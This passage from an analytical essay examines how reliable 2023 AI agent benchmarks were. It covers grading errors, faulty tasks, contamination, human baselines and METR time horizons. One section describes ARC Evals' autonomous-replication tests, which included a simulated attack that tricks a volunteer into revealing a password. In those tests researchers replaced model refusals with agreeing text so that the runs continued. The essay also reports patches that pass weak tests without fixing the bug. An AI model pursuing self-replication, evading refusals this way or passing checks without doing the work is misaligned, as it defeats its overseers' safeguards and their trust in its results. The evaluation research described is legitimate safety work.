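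Learning to issue valid commands and follow a workable routine seems to have taken little training, at least for models that could already fix bugs in a fixed workflow. The later gains from reinforcement learning are harder to attribute to abilities the models already had, especially for the smallest models. GPT-4 already made fewer elementary errors, and how much training would have helped it in 2023 remains unknown.

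## Faulty tasks, faulty graders and human baselines

Some of the tasks from 2023 were impossible as written. Some automatic graders also rejected correct work or accepted wrong work, which makes comparisons between models, scaffolds and training methods less reliable. The human scores depended on who took part and which tasks were counted.

### How grading errors affect a low score

Suppose an agent really completes a share *t* of the tasks. If the grader rejects a share *a* of its correct solutions and accepts a share *b* of its wrong ones, the reported score is

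*t*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *t*)*b*

If an agent correctly solves 4 percent of the tasks, rejecting half of its correct solutions lowers its score by 2 points. Accepting 2 percent of its wrong solutions raises the score by almost as much, because there are so many more of them. Grading errors can therefore easily double or halve a score near zero, but they would have to be extreme to hide a high success rate. If Claude 2's true success rate on SWE-bench were 20 percent, the tests would have had to reject nine in ten of its correct fixes to produce its score of 1.96 percent.

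### Correct fixes that fail the tests

Programmers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own fixes, so a different fix that is just as good can still fail them.

OpenAI considered one task, from the machine-learning package scikit-learn, nearly impossible. In the issue, a user points out that the "copy" option has no effect and asks whether they are missing something. The hidden test requires the code to warn, in the maintainers' exact words, that the option is unused and will be removed in a later version. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the maintainers settled on the wording while discussing their own fix.

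OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two further examples. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a helper function named get_annotation that the real fix created, so a fix without a function of that name fails before the tests check anything else. Jimenez and colleagues had a filter to remove such tasks, but it evidently missed this one. In a task from SymPy, an algebra package, the real pull request fixed three problems and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

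A correct fix can also fail because the project does not run properly on the grader's computer. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks for this reason, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its guide to how it runs the test. Some of these tasks have tests that need internet access, and others need software versions that conflict. The effect is usually small. Leaving these tasks out would change GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 points.

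### OpenAI's review of 1,699 tasks

In 2024 OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3, or reported another major problem.

By this rule, 38.3 percent of the tasks had an issue that was too vague, and 61.1 percent had tests that might reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped 68.3 percent of the tasks in all. It acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, since one objection was enough to remove a task. If the developers had judged independently, each would have had to object to only about 32 percent of the tasks to produce this result:

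1 − (1 − 0.318)³ ≈ 0.683

Developers looking at the same task probably agreed more often than chance would predict, so the true rate of objections was probably higher. Still, 68.3 percent of tasks had a suspected fault, which does not mean that nobody could solve them.

OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from those that remained. With the best open-source scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o resolved 33.2 percent of them, compared with 16 percent of the original suite. Part of the rise is because Verified has fewer long tasks. The developers estimated that about 22 percent of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, compared with under 10 percent in Verified. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, so removing faulty tasks evidently helped too.

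The two scores also give a rough idea of how many of the dropped tasks were impossible. If the kept tasks make up 31.7 percent of the suite, and GPT-4o resolved a share *x* of the dropped ones, then

0.317 × 33.2 + 0.683*x* = 16

which gives *x* ≈ 8 percent. GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent scored 22.4 percent on Verified and 12.47 percent on the full suite, which gives almost the same value. Both models therefore passed the tests on about one in twelve of the dropped tasks. These tasks were much harder to pass than the others, but many of them were possible.

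### The audit of 2026

By early 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9 percent and was rising slowly, so OpenAI examined the tasks that models still failed. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one.

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
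| Tests check features the task does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All serious faults | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4 percent applies only to these tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16 percent of Verified, more than the 5 to 10 percent that Epoch AI had estimated. Three developers had reviewed each faulty task in 2024 without reporting a serious problem. Unfair tests are evidently hard to recognize by reading them, and easier to recognize after a strong model has failed them repeatedly.

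If nobody could solve any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score on Verified would be 83.6 percent. Faulty tasks may therefore have accounted for most of the remaining failures of the 2026 models. They could have accounted for only a much smaller share of the failures of a model that failed 98 percent of the tasks.

### An upper bound for Claude 2

OpenAI's review can be used to estimate how high Claude 2's score could have been without the faulty tasks. The calculation makes three assumptions:

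- The 1,699 reviewed tasks are typical of the whole suite, so about 727 of the 2,294 tasks would have survived the filter.
- All the other tasks were impossible, so Claude 2's 45 successes all came from the 727.
- The remaining tasks had no faults, and all 45 of the successful patches were correct.

Claude 2's score on the good tasks would then be

1.96 / 0.317 ≈ 6.2 percent

The second assumption is very generous, since later models passed some of the dropped tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored 1.8 and 2.1 times as high on Verified as on the full suite, and the same ratios would give Claude 2 between 3.5 and 4.1 percent. The third assumption is too favorable to the tests. If 16 percent of the kept tasks were also impossible, the upper bound would rise to 7.4 percent.

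| Assumption | Claude 2's score |
|---|---|
| All tasks counted, as published | 1.96% |
| Same relative gain on Verified as GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o | 3.5–4.1% |
| All dropped tasks impossible | 6.2% |
| All dropped tasks and 16% of the rest impossible | 7.4% |

Faulty tasks therefore cannot explain the near-zero score. They may matter more when combined with other obstacles, because the effects multiply. Claude 2 resolved 4.8 percent of the tasks when it received the right files. Under the same three assumptions, removing every suspect task would raise that to at most about 15 percent.

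### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

Claude 2's true score could also be lower than 1.96 percent, because some of its 45 passing patches may not have fixed the problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes an example from seaborn, a package for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values could not handle missing data. One agent's patch removed the missing *x* values and the missing *y* values separately, then stopped with an error if there were more of one left than the other. The patch passed because every incomplete pair in the test was missing both values. It would have failed for a user whose data was missing a single *x* but not the matching *y*.

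*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the real pull request changed. A patch can therefore break a feature covered by another file and still count as resolved.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared successful patches from SWE-agent running GPT-4 Turbo to the real fixes. Of 286 tasks recorded as resolved, they examined the 251 whose logs confirmed that every test had passed.

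| Finding | Patches |
|---|---|
| Correct, but different from the real fix | 76 |
| Correct, and more thorough than the real fix | 15 |
| Solution already given in the issue or its comments | 82 |
| Incorrect fix | 32 |
| Incomplete fix | 37 |
| Changed different files or functions | 9 |

They attributed the last three groups, 31 percent of the patches, to weak tests. If the same share of Claude 2's successes were wrong, its score would fall from 1.96 percent to about 1.35 percent.

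That share may be too high. One patch that Aleithan and colleagues classified as incorrect was meant to let programmers go through a Django collection in reverse order. They objected that the patch reversed only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the real fix reversed the dictionary itself. In Python, both operations produce the same keys in the same order, so this patch was probably correct. Other research cited in *Establishing Best Practices* found a smaller problem, with agents able to pass without fixing the issue on about 5 percent of tasks in Verified and 8 percent in SWE-bench Lite. Even that changed a quarter or more of the leaderboard positions on one of the two sets.

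### Answers given in the issue

The 82 patches with leaked solutions may have been graded correctly, but the tasks were easier than they looked. In one SymPy issue, the user had already written out the code that fixed the bug, so the model only needed to copy it.

Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions in the comments below an issue as leaks, because they believed the model had received those comments. According to OpenAI, agents on SWE-bench receive only the text of the issue. Leaks therefore probably account for less than 33 percent of the successes.

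Excluding both leaks and suspected wrong fixes lowers GPT-4 Turbo's score in SWE-agent from 12.47 percent to either 3.97 or 5.49 percent, both of which the paper reports. The lower figure counts only the 91 patches that the researchers judged correct, and the higher one subtracts the 160 suspicious patches from the 286 recorded successes.

Leaks may have mattered more for Claude 2 because it usually could not see the faulty file, and a user who pastes in a fix often also provides the missing code. Nobody has reported a similar count for Claude 2's patches, but leaks can only have made its tasks easier.

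### Contamination

By 2026 contamination was a serious problem for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, with up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an option named edit_only, which the issue did not mention but the model recalled from Django's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer suite, SWE-bench Pro.

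Contamination would have raised the 2023 scores. Jimenez and colleagues found little sign of it in Claude 2's results. To look for it in other systems, Aleithan and colleagues collected new issues from November 2023 to August 2024, after the models' training data ended, and excluded those with leaked solutions.

| System | Original SWE-bench | Newer issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, retrieved files | 0.17% | 0.55% |
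| GPT-4 Turbo, retrieved files | 1.31% | 0.73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent | 12.47% | 0.55% |
| GPT-4o, AutoCodeRover | 18.83% | 3.83% |

The paper says the scores dropped significantly, but GPT-3.5's score rose. The lowest scores on the newer issues appear to represent only three or four tasks, so the changes for the two single-pass systems could be due to chance.

The agents' scores fell much too far for that, and contamination may be part of the reason. But on the newer issues, GPT-4 Turbo did no better in SWE-agent than in a single pass, although it had done nine times better in SWE-agent on the original ones. Memorized fixes should have helped it in both settings. The new tasks may also have been harder or had installation problems, so the table doesn't show how much contamination contributed.

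### Grading errors on WebArena

WebArena's graders wrongly accept some attempts and wrongly reject others. The *WebArena Verified* audit found unclear instructions and checks that did not match the task, and its repairs reduced wrongful rejections by about 11 percent for one agent. The developers of another web agent corrected incorrect labels on 71 of the 812 tasks, according to *Surfer 2* (2025).

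Two studies from 2026 had people review runs that the graders had failed. One of them, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found that 5 of 23 such runs on WebArena had succeeded. In one of those five runs, the agent had correctly listed the posts that recommended a single book. With so few runs reviewed, the true share of failed runs that had succeeded could be anywhere from about 10 to 42 percent.

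Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed GPT-5.5's failures across the 165 tasks of that smaller suite. They changed a verdict only if the site's records, screenshots or similar evidence showed that the agent had finished the task. In those cases, the agent had typically given a correct answer in the wrong format or made a change that the grader overlooked.

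| Version of the agent | Score from the grader | Score after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| 15 steps, with written guidance | 29.7% | 37.0% |
| 25 steps | 26.1% | 34.6% |
| 25 steps, with written guidance | 30.9% | 38.2% |

The grader missed 16 to 25 percent of the agent's real successes. If it had missed the same share of GPT-4's successes in 2023, GPT-4's corrected score would be 17 to 19 percent instead of 14.41 percent. This estimate is rough, because the errors depend on how an agent words its answers, and WebArena-Lite contains only tasks that had already been checked.

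Applying Dong and colleagues' figure to GPT-4 gives a much higher estimate. If 5 in 23 of its 695 failures were really successes, its score would be about 33 percent. But the reviewed runs came from later agents, which probably finished more tasks. A weaker agent that gives up or repeats itself has fewer successes for a grader to miss.

Neither study reviewed runs that the grader had passed, so neither could find errors in the agent's favor. *Establishing Best Practices* estimates that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percent. In one task, the agent must work out how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the language model used as the grader accepted an answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive. The graders that look for certain words also ignore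 the rest of the answer, so an agent can pass by listing many possible answers.

*WebArena Verified* describes a similar error in tasks that ask for information. The original grader sometimes checked only whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent could pass without reporting what was on it.

If the overstatement is in percentage points, GPT-4's true score could be as low as 9 percent. A score between 9 and 19 percent seems reasonable once these errors are combined. Even the extreme estimate of 33 percent is less than half the human score.

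### GAIA's answer key

GAIA has simpler grading, and its annotators had checked the questions. *Establishing Best Practices* assessed the suite against a checklist and found no fault with how it specified answer formats or prevented guessing. But GAIA provided no standard software for running the test, did not specify tool versions, and did not explain how to handle websites that limit requests. Two teams could therefore get different scores from the same model, though the checklist does not estimate how different.

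The checklist also lists GAIA's environment as unchanging, which seems generous for a suite that relies on live websites. Dong and colleagues reviewed 23 failed runs on AssistantBench, another suite of questions about the open web, and found that 5 failed because of problems such as broken search engines and tests meant to block automated visitors. GAIA was new when Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4, so website changes probably had little effect on that first score, but they matter more when it is compared with scores from later years.

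### How the human baselines were made

A human score is only meaningful if readers know who took part and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and any differences between the human and AI tests. If no people took part, it calls for an explanation and another point of comparison. The standard came out after the suites of 2023 and covers other subjects, but the same information is useful for interpreting human scores on those suites.

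WebArena's human score comes from five graduate students, who attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They completed 133 of the tasks (78.24 percent) and took an average of 110 seconds per task. GPT-4 attempted all 812 tasks, so templates with many versions counted more heavily in its score. The human score has a margin of sampling error of about 6 percentage points either way, and five people are too few to show how much individuals differ.

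The students probably knew sites like GitLab better than most people do, so the gap between GPT-4 and an ordinary user may be smaller than 64 points. On the other hand, about half of Zhou and colleagues' examples of human failure came from misreading the task or leaving part of it unfinished, for example by giving a travel distance instead of a time. Without these mistakes, the students would have scored about 89 percent. Better graders might raise both the students' score and GPT-4's.

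The human score of 92 percent on GAIA counts only questions that passed validation, and it comes from the same annotators who validated them. This tends to raise the score, because questions that confused the annotators were less likely to remain in the suite. Suppose people can answer 80 of 100 draft questions, and validation removes 10 of the 20 they get wrong. They would then score 80 out of 90, or 89 percent, with no change in ability.

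Removing unclear questions was still necessary, because nobody can grade answers to a question with no agreed answer. But the human score of 92 percent comes from questions selected partly because people could answer them. Selecting only questions that GPT-4 could answer would have similarly raised its score. Even if people scored 70 percent on unselected questions, that would still be more than four times GPT-4's 15 percent.

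SWE-bench has no human baseline. The programmers who originally solved its tasks could ask the maintainers questions, and the tests came with the finished fix, so their success does not imply a human score of 100 percent. As a partial substitute, the 2024 review estimated that 77.8 percent of the tasks would take less than an hour. But these estimates are the developers' guesses and assume an engineer who can work out the solution. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100 percent of the tasks.

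A fair baseline would give programmers new to each project only the issue and the code, then run the same hidden tests. If all the tasks that OpenAI dropped were impossible, these programmers could score at most about 32 percent. They would probably score higher, since GPT-4o passed some of the dropped tasks, but many of those tasks depend on details missing from the issue. Even an expert would almost certainly fail the scikit-learn task, because the tests require a warning with exact wording that the expert has never seen.

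## Which tasks the models of 2023 could finish

GPT-4 failed most of the tasks in all three suites, but it completed most of the tasks in some other agent tests from 2023. It did best when the environment listed the possible actions, or when a skilled person would have needed only a few minutes. However, it failed most tasks on websites, even though people finished them in about two minutes.

### Eight environments in AgentBench

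The broadest comparison is AgentBench, from August 2023, in which Liu and colleagues gave 27 models 1,091 test tasks. The table shows scores out of 100 for three of the models.

| Environment | What the score measures | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | Tasks completed | 78.0 | 54.0 | 16.0 |
| Card game | Wins and damage done | 74.5 | 55.5 | 33.7 |
| Online shop | How well the purchase fits the request | 61.1 | 61.4 | 64.1 |
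| Knowledge graph | Overlap with the correct answers | 58.8 | 41.3 | 25.9 |
| Linux shell | Tasks completed | 42.4 | 18.1 | 32.6 |
| Database | Tasks completed | 32.0 | 27.3 | 36.7 |
| Websites | Single steps right | 29.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Share of the solution guessed | 16.6 | 8.4 | 10.5 |

GPT-4 scored highest on household tasks, such as putting a pan on the dining table in a simulated home. Liu and colleagues estimated that each task took about 35 turns. By the compounding formula, a 78 percent success rate over 35 turns requires 99.3 percent reliability per turn. But GPT-4 only had to choose from a list of allowed actions, and a wrong choice, such as opening an empty cabinet, usually only wasted a turn. Having many steps was evidently not a great obstacle when each step was easy and mistakes did little harm.

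GPT-4's card game score is partly due to a weak opponent. GPT-4 commanded a team of four fish against a simple program that chose its moves at random or by fixed rules. The score is 0.7 times the win rate plus 0.3 times the damage rate, so to score as it did, GPT-4 must have won at least 64 percent of its games, though the test set contained only 20.

Partial credit raised the scores in the online shop, where a model earned points for a product that matched only part of the request. All eight commercial models scored between 49 and 65.

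The knowledge graph is a database of about 45 million people, places and things and the relations between them. One question was who designed a rocket engine with a certain fuel and cycle. Answering took at least five queries. Liu and colleagues made this easier by supplying seven ready-made query tools, the names of the items to start from, and a fully worked example. The models had produced almost nothing useful without an example.

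In the Linux shell, GPT-4 completed 61 of 144 tasks, such as counting the users whose home folders are in an unusual place. GPT-4 had also written many of these tasks, which may have helped it a little. It scored lowest on the puzzles, where it had to work out the explanation of a strange story by asking up to 25 yes-or-no questions, with no list of options to choose from.

The website score of 29 measures accuracy on single steps of Mind2Web tasks. A model with that step accuracy probably finished very few whole tasks, as in the original Mind2Web experiments.

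### Old and new machine-learning tasks

*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, October 2023) introduced MLAgentBench, a suite of 15 machine-learning tasks. In one, the agent starts with a simple program for classifying small photos and has to improve the program's performance by more than 10 percent. The agent can read and edit files, run Python code and look at the results. GPT-4 attempted each task eight times, with up to 30 actions per attempt.

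GPT-4's results varied widely by task. On a well-studied dataset for sorting scientific papers by subject, it beat the starting program in almost 90 percent of its runs. On recent contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, it succeeded in some runs but never more than 30 percent. It scored zero on BabyLM, a research challenge that involves training a language model on only 10 million words. No agent completed either of the two tasks that involved writing research tools, though a few runs came close.

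Contamination is one possible reason for the difference. Programmers have published many solutions for the older datasets, and some of them were probably in GPT-4's training data. Huang and colleagues included contests that were two to ten months old to test agents on unfamiliar problems.

But the newer tasks were also harder in other ways. BabyLM came with a large codebase and had no agreed best approach for an agent to copy. The suite therefore cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty. Eight runs are also too few to show that a task was impossible for GPT-4.

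The published version, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), has 13 tasks and adds newer models. The best of these, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5 percent of runs on average, but its success rate ranged even more widely across tasks, from 100 percent on older datasets to zero on some recent Kaggle contests. The average success rate on such a suite depends mostly on its mix of old and new tasks.

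### Twelve tests of autonomy

ARC Evals, the group now called METR, wanted to know whether an agent could operate without human help. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) define "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an agent's ability to earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines and change strategy when a plan fails. They tested this indirectly with 12 smaller tasks, and expected an agent with the full ability to complete most or all of them.

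The tasks ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to tricking a volunteer into revealing a password in a simulated attack. Others included looking up an election result on Wikipedia, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and installing an open language model on a rented server.

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three with GPT-4 and one with an early version of Claude. The simplest could only run commands, while the others could also browse the web and hand parts of a task to new copies of the model. Each agent attempted each task once, and a person judged whether it had completed the task fully, partly or not at all.

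The researchers wanted to measure the agents' ability, so when a model refused to continue, they replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to make a plan, and the model usually carried on. They replaced ten refusals in one run. Without these changes, some of the failures would have reflected the models' safety training instead of a lack of ability.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they did not get past the difficulties in complex tasks. In one run of more than a hundred actions, GPT-4 had a fresh copy of itself research a student but did not tell it which university the student attended. The copy researched someone else with the same name, and GPT-4 used the wrong person's details in its later work.

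Kinniment and colleagues judged these agents to be far from capable of autonomous replication. But they warned that their tests could not rule out that ability in near-future agents, particularly those built on next-generation models with perhaps 100 times the effective computation. They also expected that fine-tuning the existing models could produce substantially more competent agents, even if the training was for something else, such as making a more helpful assistant. Open models have since improved when trained to act, which is consistent with that expectation, but nobody has published the same experiment with GPT-4.

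### How METR estimates a time horizon

A collection of unrelated tasks gives only a vague idea of where a model's ability ends. METR's solution was to measure all tasks on one scale, the time that a skilled person needs. The method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* has four steps:

1. People with relevant experience attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or the researchers' estimate if nobody's time is available.
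2. Each model attempts each task about eight times in a simple scaffold that can run Python and shell commands.
3. A program fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results, with its success rate falling as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 percent.

The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people who set the times made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the length of the task, the chance of success is

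*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where *β* determines how steeply the curve falls. In METR's data the average *β* is about 0.6, which means that doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

METR originally estimated a time horizon of 5.4 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more and better tasks, lowered this estimate to 3.5 minutes, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. It also lowered the estimate for the GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Two months later, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but affected earlier ones less.

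The scaffold also affects these estimates. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a horizon on the original tasks of 9.2 minutes with METR's old testing software and 6.0 minutes with its replacement.

The percentages in the next table are rough estimates of GPT-4's success rates, not measurements. They come from the formula, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the average *β*.

| Time for a skilled person | Example | Expected success |
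|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names | 98% |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 75% |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 31% |
| 56 minutes | Write a program to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 8% |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 1% |

GPT-4 could thus usually finish a quick look-up but not a small repair. METR found that the tasks models finish 80 percent of the time are four to six times shorter than those they finish 50 percent of the time, which for GPT-4 would mean tasks of less than a minute.

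As a rough check on SWE-bench, the same curve predicts a success rate of about 22 percent on 15-minute tasks and 8 percent on one-hour tasks. OpenAI's reviewers judged that most SWE-bench tasks would take an engineer less than an hour, so GPT-4 Turbo's score of 12.5 percent in SWE-agent is about what the curve predicts. The model's single-pass score of 1.3 percent is far lower.

### Web tasks that took people two minutes

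WebArena's human participants took an average of 110 seconds per task, which is well within GPT-4's time horizon on software tasks. The table compares GPT-4's actual scores with the success rates METR's curve predicts. The GAIA scores are for GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins.

| Tasks | Average human time | Expected from METR's curve | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 110 seconds | 64% | 14% |
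| GAIA, Level 1 | 6.8 minutes | 36% | 30% |
| GAIA, Level 2 | 10.5 minutes | 28% | 10% |
| GAIA, Level 3 | 17.7 minutes | 20% | 0% |

The calculation treats all tasks in the same row as if they took that row's average time, so small differences mean little. GPT-4 did about as well as expected on the easiest GAIA questions and clearly worse on the harder ones, which often combine web searches with images or files. The gap is largest on WebArena, where GPT-4 should have completed almost half of the tasks even if its true horizon were at the bottom of METR's range.

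Running the formula backwards from a score of 14.4 percent on 110-second tasks gives a horizon of about 14 seconds on websites, one-fifteenth of GPT-4's horizon on software.

Later models showed a similar gap. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used published scores to estimate horizons on several other suites. As of March 2025, the best models had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on WebArena and OSWorld, a suite of desktop computer tasks, than on software and reasoning problems. These estimates are rough because METR had only overall scores for some suites and had to assume a value of *β*. But the scores themselves were low for such short tasks. On OSWorld, people took a median of about 112 seconds per task and completed about 73 percent of the tasks, while the best systems of the time completed a little over 40 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute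 AGI*.

METR suggests poor tools as one explanation, since OSWorld attributes 75 percent of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks can't explain GPT-4's score on WebArena, where the model chose links and buttons by number.

The interface still seems to have caused much of the problem. By the same calculation, GPT-4 Turbo had a web horizon of about 17 seconds in the original WebArena agent and 80 seconds in AgentOccam, which had fewer actions and simpler pages. METR's estimate for GPT-4 Turbo on software is 3.6 minutes, less than three times the AgentOccam figure. The comparison is inexact because AgentOccam used a later version of GPT-4 Turbo and its developers tuned it on some of the WebArena tasks.

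Human times may also make web tasks look easier than they are, because WebArena's student participants probably already knew sites of this kind. Familiarity can save a lot of time. On a few issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a model to a new hire or a remote contractor, not to an experienced employee. If a newcomer needed five times as long as the students on WebArena, METR's curve would predict a score of about 30 percent for GPT-4.

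Some of METR's short software tasks may be easier for models than the human completion times suggest, because a model can read the instructions in seconds. In recordings of people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR found that they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Websites also give less useful feedback than code. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but an agent that opens a page of recent best sellers gets no warning that the user wanted the figures for 2022. METR found that agents did worse on tasks that lacked clear feedback and on tasks that required them to look for relevant information themselves. Many WebArena tasks have both features, which made them harder for GPT-4 than the students' short completion times suggest.

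### Scores by early 2026

By early 2026 the best agents had scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and above 70 percent on WebArena, and in 2025 automatic agents had reached about 65 percent on GAIA's public questions. Most of the tasks were therefore possible for a language model with suitable tools, but these scores are not evidence that GPT-4 was close to completing them. On METR's revised scale, the horizon rose about 90-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With the same *β* as before, that would raise the expected score on a suite of one-hour tasks from 8 to 81 percent. A suite of about equally difficult tasks can therefore go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved within a few years, even if the first models lacked much of the ability it required.
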